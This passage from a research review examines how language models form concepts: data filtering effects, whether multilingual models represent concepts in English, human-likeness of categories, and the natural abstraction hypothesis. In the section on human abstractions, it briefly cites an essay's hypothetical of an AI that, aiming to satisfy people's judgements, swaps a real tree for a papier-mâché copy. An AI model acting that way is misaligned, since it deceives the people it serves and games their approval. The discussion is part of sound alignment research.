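One filtered model's mistakes suggest that it lacked concepts as well as facts. Asked about bone cysts, it called them "a type of bacteria". Yet a linear probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. The probe did much worse at telling neurology text from infectious disease text. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models mainly distinguish tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not. If so, the probe may be detecting only that medical text is unfamiliar to the models, rather than a surviving concept of medicine.

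Ordinary quality filters rarely remove a subject this thoroughly, and some help models learn more. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary FineWeb. At that scale, models learned more medicine from pages selected for educational content.

Adding text that developers usually remove can make a concept clearer too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with a billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as 25% of the text. They expected a rare concept to share its direction in the hidden states with unrelated ones, and measured this as entanglement:

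entanglement of *i* = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts *j*

Here each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, so a concept's entanglement is its highest absolute cosine similarity to any other concept. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as a concept became more common in the training data.

Probes for toxic text were only about 1 percentage point more accurate on average in language models trained with 4chan data than in those trained without it. The models with 4chan data wrote more toxic text at first, but when the researchers pushed the models' hidden states away from the toxic direction, those trained with moderate amounts of 4chan data wrote less toxic text than those trained with none. This suggests that the models with 4chan data used a clearer concept of toxicity. The evidence is weaker than for medicine because these models also trained on more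 text overall.

Models can sometimes learn specific facts and grammatical patterns despite gaps in their training text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of this kind of learning. Removing or disguising the names of people and places made models less likely to learn facts about them. In one study, however, models recalled some facts even though the researchers had found no training text that mentioned both things the fact connects, such as a capital and its country. The researchers attribute this to guesses at likely answers and to learning from related facts. In another study, Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and models still learned to accept such phrases from similar ones.

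A model can learn a phrase's form without learning its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested small models on sentences like "He can't walk, let alone run", where the second action has to be the harder one. The models learned where "let alone" can appear in a sentence but didn't learn this rule about its meaning, even when the training text included the phrase.

Later training can hide the effects of filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without ordinary discussion of AI, where both training sets also included added text about well-behaved AI. A small difference in the models' behaviour largely disappeared after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiment measured behaviour, so the models might still have differed internally.

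None of these studies removed a dialect and then tested the concepts it expresses. Judging by the medical results, a model trained without African American Language might still recognise a post as unusual English but fail to distinguish "he be driving" (he drives habitually) from "he driving" (he is driving now).

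## Whether multilingual models represent concepts in English

Most large training sets contain far more English than any other language, partly because developers filter for it. Models trained on them can still answer in French or Chinese, and researchers have asked whether such a model "thinks in English" on the way. The phrase covers several claims that make different predictions:

| Claim | What it means | What it predicts |
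|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | The middle layers represent "tea", "thé" and 茶 in much the same way | A concept taken from a prompt in one language works in a prompt in another, and this doesn't depend on training with English |
| English lean | The shared representation is closer to English words than to other languages' words | The lean grows with the share of English in the training text |
| Translation through English | The model turns its input into English wording, works on that, and translates the result | Distinctions that English wording leaves out go missing |

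French and German both distinguish a familiar "you" (*tu*, *du*) from a polite one (*vous*, *Sie*). A model that translated French into German through English wording would lose this distinction, because English uses "you" for both, and would often choose the wrong German word.

### Reading a middle layer

Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's and so gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. Suppose a prompt asks for the Chinese translation of "thé". With invented numbers, the lens might give:

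| Layer | " tea" | 茶 | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Last | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English. They gave it non-English prompts with a single correct next token and tracked its hidden state from layer to layer. The English version of the answer became likely in the middle layers, before the version in the prompt's language. They concluded that the model has an abstract "concept space" that is closer to English than to the input languages.

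The conclusion is that models lean towards English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) goes further, summarising this and similar work as suggesting that models translate into English, reason in English and translate back. A hidden state can be closest to " tea" without being an English word, because it may also contain information that " tea" does not express.

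Some of the English in the middle layers may reflect the form of the output rather than its content. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracked English function words, such as "the", while a model translated from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. Their combined probability rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic letters had a probability of at most 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33. The study interprets these results as the model first defaulting to English and other common Latin-script languages, and only later committing to the target language. But the source text was English, so part of the signal could be left over from the input.

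### Words that the lens cannot name

The logit lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, which contains many whole English words but only fragments of words in many other languages. Mehta and colleagues found, for instance, that Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for English.

If a tokenizer splits the Amharic word for "tea", ሻይ, into bytes, its first token is byte 225, which also begins every other word in Amharic script and all words in Georgian and Khmer script. The Amharic word then has no token of its own, unlike the English word, which has " tea". A hidden state that represented tea without favoring any language could therefore still be decoded as English.

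Researchers often leave out words that are split into several tokens. Wendler and colleagues required single-token answers, and Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, kept only translation pairs that were single tokens. This makes the comparison fairer, but it restricts the evidence to common words in languages that the vocabulary covers well. Newer lenses, such as the Jacobian lens, have the same limit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduces this lens, which estimates how a hidden state would affect the model's later outputs on average. According to the paper, the basic version identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

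Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much evidence that models represent concepts in English depends on the method used. They first repeated the translation test between pairs of non-English languages and, for each language, added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer. Llama 2 still gave English words fairly high probabilities. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker again in Apertus, two models with stronger multilingual abilities. This method can include words that are split into several tokens, but a single-byte token can begin thousands of unrelated words, so the sum may overstate the target language's probability.

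They then applied three methods to the same hidden states, using exam questions in ten languages other than English:

- The ordinary logit lens gave English the most weight.
- The tuned lens, which learns to adjust each layer's hidden states before reading them, favoured the language of the question.
- A geometric probe, which learns where hidden states for each language usually lie and doesn't use the vocabulary, also gave English less weight.

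The geometric probe and the lens often gave different results for which language was dominant, throughout training in both models the researchers followed. In Apertus, when the geometric probe assigned a hidden state to a language other than the question's, that language was almost never English.

This is good evidence that the ordinary lens can exaggerate English, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary is the reason. The other methods have biases too. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final layer, which pulls its readings towards the output language. The geometric probe is trained on hidden states grouped by input language, so it could be detecting the script or how the tokenizer splits the text. A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same text, give only one whole-word tokens for a language such as Amharic, and compare how often the ordinary lens produces English.

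He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, found a related problem in lenses fitted to sample text. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK and read one hidden state with two Jacobian lenses. The lens fitted on English text gave "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text gave "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

In Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese text gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. The plain logit lens has no fitted part, so it avoids this fault. But according to He and colleagues, the Anthropic paper treated English tokens from a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was computing in English, an inference that now looks unsafe.

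He and colleagues also broke the output vectors of all tokens into shared features, much as a sparse autoencoder does with hidden states. At the layer used in the London example, the two lenses gave different tokens for 51% of prompts, but in 75% the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens. "London" and "伦敦" may therefore be two labels for much the same content.

### Moving concepts between languages

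Interventions avoid some of these problems because they test how a hidden state affects the model's output. Suppose one prompt asks for the German translation of *thé*, French for "tea", and another asks for the Chinese translation of *perro*, Spanish for "dog". A researcher copies a middle-layer hidden state from the first prompt into the second. If the model then writes 茶, Chinese for "tea", the copied state has changed the concept but not the output language.

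In *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) transplanted hidden states between prompts and concluded that the model contains language-agnostic concept representations. Their work, including a 2025 version, showed that transplants can separate the concept from the output language. This is evidence against each language having its own set of concepts, but it doesn't rule out translation through English, because a hidden state that represented the English word "tea" could pass the same test.

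Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested negation, which languages express very differently. English adds "not", French puts *ne* and *pas* around the verb, and Vietnamese puts *không* before it. The researchers took 150 pairs of sentences in each of four languages that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They computed a direction for each language from the hidden states of its pairs:

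d = average of (h_negative − h_positive)

They then added a multiple of *d* to the hidden states of new sentences while the model translated them. A positive multiple should add negation to the translation and a negative one should remove it. A trial counted as a success only if the rest of the content and the output language stayed the same.

The table gives success rates for directions computed from English sentences alone, tested on four further languages. The first figure is for adding negation and the second for removing it:

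| Source language | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 98%, 99% | 99%, 96% | 98%, 92% |
| Hindi | 97%, 94% | 98%, 96% | 89%, 88% |
| Arabic | 100%, 97% | 100%, 95% | 96%, 95% |
| Indonesian | 99%, 98% | 98%, 99% | 86%, 89% |

Random directions typically failed. Directions from Vietnamese, French and Chinese, like the English one, also worked in other languages. Across six models, the average success rate for transfer between languages was between 80% and 95%. Some language pairs did worse. For example, Llama's French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences. The directions partly overlapped, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82.

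The effect extended beyond the word "not". The models had translated 44 negative Chinese sentences without an explicit negative, for example with "unwilling". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 68% of these translations, as when "unwilling" became "want".

This is strong evidence that models share the concept of negation across languages. It is weaker evidence on whether they represent that concept in English, because the instructions and most of the translations were in English, although the researchers found nearly identical directions when they changed the target language. Negation is also an easy case, since every language has it.

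Nguyen and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), who used sparse autoencoders and found grammatical concepts shared across very different languages. Brinkmann and colleagues found that features for negation were only weakly shared, but they did not test those features with interventions. Nguyen and colleagues found single features that controlled negation across languages, including one in Gemma 3 4B that worked at least 91% of the time in each of the four main languages. The disagreement about negation may come from the choice of models or features.

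According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found that this kind of steering worked better for some languages than others. A bias toward English could cause such differences, but so could weaker processing of some languages in the final layers, after the shared concepts have formed.

### Where the lean comes from

Harrasse and colleagues tested the effect of training text directly. They trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. Another model was trained without English. The tokenizers were trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so they can't explain differences in results between the mixtures.

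The researchers analysed the models with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It approximates the models' feed-forward steps with features that can act on several later layers, which lets researchers trace how one feature affects another. They scored how evenly each feature was active across the five languages:

score = −Σ_l p_l log(p_l) / log(5)

Here p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language *l*. A feature active in one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

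In every mixture, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English had the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6, so sharing doesn't depend on English. Harrasse and colleagues call sharing a property of the architecture, but this goes beyond the evidence because their main experiment varied the training text, not the architecture. Their four-layer models lacked the pattern, which suggests only that depth matters.

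Raising English's share of the training data strengthened the lean toward English, increasing the overlap between other languages' features and English features from 77% to 84%. The other languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89%, so English was not the language most similar to the rest.

A feature that is active in many languages need not represent a shared concept. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features of Llama 3.1 8B that were active in every sample sentence of a language. Nearly all of them were also active for sequences of random tokens, and many seemed to respond to things like punctuation and spaces. Nguyen and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which most features that recurred across languages did not have the same causal effect in each language.

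Harrasse and colleagues' traces of individual predictions are better evidence. For prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the features that led to the answer formed multilingual groups in the middle layers. The output language depended on a few features in the late layers. Turning off one language's features and turning on another's made words in the new language much more likely, though a perfect prediction usually needed further adjustments.

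Comparisons of larger models also suggest that the languages in the training text affect a model's internal representations, although these models differ in other ways. Bayazit and colleagues cite work by Zhong and colleagues (2025) in which models trained mainly on other languages had different pivot languages from models trained mainly on English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that hidden states for languages with plenty of training text are more similar to those for English.

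*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared Qwen3 with two models adapted for Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Qwen3 shifted towards English tokens in earlier layers. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages. The lens read only the first token of each model's written reasoning, so the final difference may just reflect the language each model was about to write in.

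Further training in a new language doesn't necessarily stop a model from favoring its original language. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Alabi and colleagues in which models adapted to a new language kept forming predictions in the original language until the final layers.

Shared concepts also don't guarantee equal performance across languages. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, most of the changes occurred in its late layers, where it turns shared concepts into words. Arabic had an additional problem at the input, because even the balanced tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments that the first few layers had to reassemble.

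### Whether code has a pivot language

Earlier studies disagreed about which programming language, if any, has a central role like the one researchers attribute to English. Diera and colleagues used three code models to compare solutions to the same problems in 11 programming languages.

They found two faults in the usual comparison of hidden states by cosine similarity. Unrelated pieces of code had an average similarity between 0.74 and 0.98 because their vectors shared a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Program length also distorted the results. In one model, the correlation between a language's similarity to English and the length of its programs was as strong as 0.96.

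After correcting for both, the researchers found that no programming language was at the centre in all three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English descriptions of the problems. Shared words don't explain this, since Java shared the most words with the descriptions but was among the furthest from them.

They also tested how well each language works as an intermediate between two others. They mapped the hidden states of the other two languages into its space, then checked whether solutions to the same problem were close together. Python ranked second of 11 for linking English to code but tenth for linking programming languages to one another, where PHP, C++ and JavaScript were almost tied for first. The researchers imposed these mappings, so the results don't show that a model itself uses any language as an intermediate.

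The central language can therefore depend on what a study compares. English may similarly be closest to a model's output vocabulary without being at the centre of its shared concepts. Comparisons between human languages could have the same faults as those between programming languages, because the same content takes very different numbers of tokens in different languages.

### Concepts that English lacks

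Translation through English would have the most serious consequences, because later layers could not recover distinctions lost in the English wording. The effects of a lean toward English would be subtler. French and German each have two common verbs for "know", one for facts (*savoir*, *wissen*) and one for people and places (*connaître*, *kennen*). A model with a strong lean might represent the two verbs as more alike than French or German speakers do, and so draw some wrong inferences while still choosing the right verb most of the time.

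There is little direct evidence on such cases. Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for determiners, such as "the", remained largely language-specific. Unlike English determiners, French ones mark gender, so models may keep grammatical gender in features specific to French. But a model could also add gender in its final layers, because gender is a fixed property of each noun. The choice between *tu* and *vous* is a better test, because it depends on who is speaking to whom. None of these studies reports whether that information survives in the middle layers when a model translates from French into German.

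The closest thing to a direct example is Arabic *qalb*, "heart". In the model trained on 20% English, Harrasse and colleagues found features that linked it to an older sense of "change" or "transformation", a link that the English word "heart" doesn't have. They interpret this as the model recovering a deep etymological relation. More simply, the model may have connected *qalb* with the verb *qalaba*, "to turn over", because Arabic usually omits short vowels in writing, so the two words are spelled the same. Either way, the model kept an association that it could not have learned from English, but the evidence is limited to one word in one small model.

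Wong and colleagues usually found fewer than five language-specific features per language. Removing the top two at each layer made predictions worse in that language and hardly affected others. But their method kept only features that were active in every sample sentence, so it could find markers of Portuguese as a whole but not a feature for a single Portuguese word. The low count therefore doesn't show that models have almost no concepts specific to one language.

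English was an exception, with even fewer specific features, and removing them had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with the model's general concepts. Their method may also partly explain the result. It discarded any feature that random tokens reliably activated, and because the vocabulary those tokens came from contains many English words, it may have discarded features specific to English.

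A lens is no help with words that have no English equivalent, such as Portuguese *saudade*, a longing for someone or something absent. If the vocabulary has no token for *saudade*, a lens may give "longing" whether or not the model distinguishes the two concepts. Interventions could test this better. Harrasse and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could measure how distinct *savoir* and *connaître* remain as the share of English in the training data rises, and test whether swapping the two verbs' hidden states changes what the model infers.

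## Whether the resulting concepts are human-like, and why

Even if a model's concept works the same way in French, Hindi and English, it may differ from the one that speakers of those languages have. Psychologists have long studied human concepts by asking people which things belong together, which members of a group are the best examples, and what a word brings to mind. In similar tests, language models match people fairly well on broad categories but much less well on finer distinctions.

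### Categories and their typical members

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. They see a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses human data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from Rosch's work and a similar 1978 study. It compares these data with the vectors of more than 40 models, most with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters.

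To test categories, they grouped each model's vectors with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. They then measured how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category, using adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (shared information − amount expected by chance) / (upper limit − amount expected by chance)

A score of 0 means the groupings agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they are identical. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an early masked model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older programs that learn one vector per word from the words around it, also rivalled recent language models.

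To test typicality, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared it with human typicality ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models. It was 0.38 for BERT, but below 0.15 for most models that predict text from left to right. The layers that separated categories best matched the typicality ratings less well than the input vectors did.

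A model can do well on the category test if its vectors for chairs are closer to those for tables than to those for oranges. To do well on the typicality test, it must put the members of a category in the right order, and that order depends heavily on the vector for one word, the category name. That vector reflects how people use the word as well as what it means. Writers may rarely call a robin a bird, for example, because readers already know that it is one.

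Asking a model directly for typicality ratings can give a closer match to human ratings. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings were comparable to human participants', with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. A model may therefore have information about typicality that distances between its vectors don't reveal. It may also be repeating what people have written, since robins and penguins are standard examples in psychology textbooks.

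Pedrotti and colleagues tested more specific categories by asking 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and pasta. Models given the same task matched people poorly overall, though foods were easiest and plants hardest for both. Llama 3.1 70B was the best model at producing real expressions, but 18% of its answers were missing from a large Italian corpus. Many of these extended a pattern of words. For example, the model produced a nonexistent "red California fir" from the names of real fir trees, and a thirteen-armed candelabrum from a five-armed one.

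Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They scored each set of categories by adding the information a category gives about its members to the average squared distance of members from the category's centre. Lower scores count as more efficient, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. This is weak evidence that models and people think differently, because the distances come from the models' vectors and k-means chooses clusters to make those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if people and models had very similar concepts.

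### What abstract words bring to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested how 21 models relate abstract words to experience. It repeated an experiment in which people had listed properties, situations or associations for abstract nouns. Each model gave four answers for each of 293 nouns, and another model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or physical, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal. For "art", "painting" would be a sensory answer and "awe" would be an emotional one.

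The main score measures whether the same words evoke the same kinds of answer in models and people. Suppose half of people's answers for "adventure" are sensory and only a tenth of their answers for "theory" are. A model with these shares reversed would give sensory answers as often as people on average, but for the wrong words. The researchers therefore correlated the models' shares with people's across all 293 words for each kind of answer, then averaged the four correlations.

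| | Average | Sensory | Emotional | Social | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of people (estimate) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The best of the 21 models reached about 0.38. Compared with people, models gave more verbal associations and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. Larger and generally stronger models were not reliably closer to people.

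The human figure of 0.97 measures agreement between the averages of two groups. Averaging cancels out individual differences, so two individuals would agree less. The original participants answered about German words, while the models received English translations. But a second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and sorted the answers differently, found a similar gap. The best models reached about 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people.

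Models came much closer to people when the question named the property to judge. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour and taste, and the best model's correlation with people was only about 0.1 below the human level. In two Gemma 3 models, the researchers found sparse autoencoder features that tracked some of these dimensions, and strengthening a feature made the model give more answers of the matching kind. The models therefore have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when answering freely.

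### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The broad agreement on categories still needs an explanation. One possibility is that the world itself makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out this idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which divides it into three claims:

1. **The world can be summarised.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far from the system.
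2. **People use these summaries.** They are the concepts of everyday thought and language.
3. **Other learners converge on them.** Many kinds of mind or program will learn roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth illustrates the first claim with balls bouncing around in a sealed box without losing energy. Any small uncertainty about a ball's position grows with each collision, so the exact positions soon become unpredictable, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone predicting the state of the box much later can use only these quantities.

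Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because people's goals concern things like trees and other people, not arrangements of atoms. If an AI system learns the same concepts, its developers can use them to specify what they want. Otherwise, a system instructed to protect forests might have a slightly different concept of a forest, and the difference might appear only in unusual situations.

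### Whether anyone told the models

Language models seem to provide evidence for the third claim. The argument goes like this:

1. Language models form human-like concepts.
2. Nobody told them to.
3. The concepts are therefore natural.

The first premise is roughly true of broad categories but much less so of typicality and free association. The second is true in that no programmer writes a definition of "tree" into a model, but the model's design and training text can both supply human concepts without one.

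A tokenizer supplies many human words as ready-made units. Zimmerman and colleagues conjecture that tokenizers find meaningful units partly because similar pressures for efficiency shaped human language. But these units don't always match human concepts. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that the different meanings of "tree" have to share the same tokens. Haslett's experiments suggest that an accidental shared token can lead a model to treat unrelated words as similar.

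Word2Vec and GloVe have no attention layers or positional encodings, yet they group items into broad categories about as well as much larger models. This suggests that learning such categories doesn't depend on most of a transformer's design. However, both programs normally take whole words as their units, which is an even stronger linguistic prior than a subword vocabulary. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their results and the way models split words, but the models differed in many other ways that could have hidden an effect.

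The training text is a bigger problem for the second premise. Whenever someone writes "tree" about a particular thing, the text records a human decision about what counts as a tree. Training rewards a model for predicting such decisions, so the model receives an enormous number of human-labelled examples, even though nobody presents them as such.

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* adds that the most useful concept for predicting what people write is the one they actually apply, including their mistakes. If people can't distinguish a convincing artificial tree from a real one, they will write about both as trees, so a model that predicts their writing well needs to know what people will call a tree, even when they are wrong. The essay argues that this matters for alignment, because an AI system that aims to satisfy people's judgements could replace a tree with a papier-mâché copy.

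A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the world shaped human concepts. Someone who knows that a thing is a tree can predict much else about it, such as that it has a trunk, roots and leaves. Words for groups of things that share properties are useful, so human text contains information about how the world is organised. On this view, a model that learns "tree" from people is learning indirectly about the world.

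This is a good reply to the idea that models' concepts are merely human conventions, but the argument still fails. If one student copies another's correct answers, both sets of answers are right, but the teacher has evidence of only one student's ability. Likewise, a model that learned its concepts from human writing adds little evidence that independent learners would converge on them. The reply is also stronger for concepts like "tree" than for conventions like the gender of the French word for tea.

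### Convergence without natural concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, offers a weaker explanation based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast and efficiently, though their ancestors were very different. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid and octopuses, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies.

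According to the essay, learners with similar data and pressures tend to form similar concepts, but a change in design or training may produce different ones. Some shared influences are nearly universal, such as physics and the resources that computation requires. Others apply to fewer learners, such as the size of the things a learner deals with, its senses, and whether it learns from human data. On the essay's account, aliens would probably discover arithmetic, but they would be more likely to share our concepts of chairs and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

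Image classifiers show how design can affect a concept. An ordinary classifier usually agrees with people about what is in a photograph, but a change that people barely notice can make it identify an apple as a toaster. Ordinary classifiers had seemed to share people's concepts only because nobody had tested them on such images. The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of each image. Misleading these classifiers took more recognisable changes. When a cloud was altered to look like a mountain, for example, it gained a dark outline and its white parts became snow.

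*Abstractions are not Natural* goes further and attributes almost all convergence to similarities between the learners. If two systems were identical except that one had a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first would form a concept of blue. Different goals can also lead to different concepts. If one system earns points for blackening the top half of a grid and another for whitening its outer rim, "top half" is useful only to the first. The essay argues that if the hypothesis requires the same senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

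Wentworth replied that learners need similar surroundings to converge on the same concepts, but not similar senses or goals, provided they become capable enough. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they eventually found the concept useful. Wentworth accepts that the hypothesis would be less credible if capable, general-purpose systems with different goals did not converge. The hypothesis is therefore testable in principle, though a defender could always argue that any systems that failed to converge weren't yet capable enough.

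The results for abstract words fit the weaker explanation better. The 21 models agreed with one another more than with people, so agreement between models isn't enough to show that a concept is natural, or even human-like. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that similar training text and post-training may partly explain why the models agree with one another more.

### Agreement between vision and language models

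Vision models learn from pixels, so a tokenizer cannot explain the concepts they form. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. To test it, researchers give images to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each image and its caption, they find the *k* nearest images and the *k* nearest captions, then count how many belong to the same pairs:

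agreement = number of shared neighbours / *k*

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.135 on this test, where chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million pairs, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell to 0.008. It fell much less between two vision models or two language models.

The larger collection is a stricter test because it offers closer matches. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues kept *k* at about 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew, agreement stayed stable. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the items within them differently.

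Short captions leave out many details, which could explain part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure dominated by the broadest differences between items, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% as high as agreement between vision models. On a measure that compared the full ordering of similarities, it was only 51% to 58% as high. Shani and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared language models with people, who broadly agreed on categories but only weakly within them.

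Researchers disagree about whether better models converge more. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that after a statistical correction, overall similarity no longer rises with model size, but agreement about near neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues respond that comparing ten neighbours out of about a thousand still measures agreement only on broad categories.

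Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the link between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model depends on the quality of the captions. Scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.66 with agreement when people had written detailed captions, but only 0.26 and 0.46 with two sets of shorter captions. Scores on school mathematics had no significant relation to agreement. These tests also used 1,024 pairs, so they don't answer the objection about finer distinctions.

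Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used intervention to test whether a language model's concepts agree with those of image classifiers. For each word, they used the Jacobian lens to find the direction in the language model's hidden states that most increases the chance of that word appearing in the output. They found analogous directions for the classes in 19 image classifiers that had never trained on text, then used a rotation to map one set of directions onto the other. Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so the mapping can work only if both models arrange their concepts in a similar pattern.

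Each rotation was fitted on fewer than 600 class names and tested on 120 others. Adding the rotated direction for a new word to an image classifier raised the score of the matching class above almost all the rest. Directions from the classifiers also worked in a language model. This is stronger evidence than similar distances alone, because the shared pattern affects what the models do.

These results make it unlikely that tokenizers or positional encodings explain all the broad agreement between models. But the classifiers still received human concepts, though not human sentences, because they were trained to sort images into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and labelled. Koepke and colleagues' main vision model, DINOv2, learned without such labels, which makes it better evidence. Its training images still reflect human choices, because people decide what to photograph and usually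 put the object that interests them in the middle of the frame.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision models and language models also share subtler distinctions that match human judgements. This agreement could reflect the world, human choices about what to photograph and describe, or both.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

To find out where a concept comes from, researchers need to change one possible source at a time and then repeat the comparison with people:

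| Change | Keep the same | What it would mean if the match with people got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Text and network | Human-like units had helped to produce the match |
| Positional encoding | Text, network and tokenizer | The match had depended on how the model represents word order |
| Training text | Design | The removed text had supplied part of the match |
| Human data replaced by simulations or automatic sensors | The things the data describes | Human choices about what to record or describe had contributed |

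None of the comparisons of categories, typicality or associations described here isolates any of the first three changes. BERT's lead over much larger models suggests that design matters, perhaps because BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap. But BERT also differs from those models in its training text, tokenizer and size, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

The most relevant language experiments tested a preference for recent words, but they compared models with human reading times, which show how people process a sentence rather than which things they group together. Fort and colleagues' experiments provide closer evidence about concepts, since a change in training made their classifiers' mistakes easier for people to understand, but those classifiers work with images.

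Researchers already have most of what they need to test whether tokenization affects how human-like a model's concepts are. Shani and colleagues have released the human data for their 1,049 items, and the 14 *TokSuite* models differ mainly in their tokenizers. If tokenization does have an effect, category and typicality scores should vary more across these models than across repeated training runs with the same tokenizer. Items that share a misleading token should also end up in the wrong cluster more often than other items. Even Word2Vec and GloVe reproduce broad categories, so these may change little with the tokenizer, and typicality is probably the more sensitive test.

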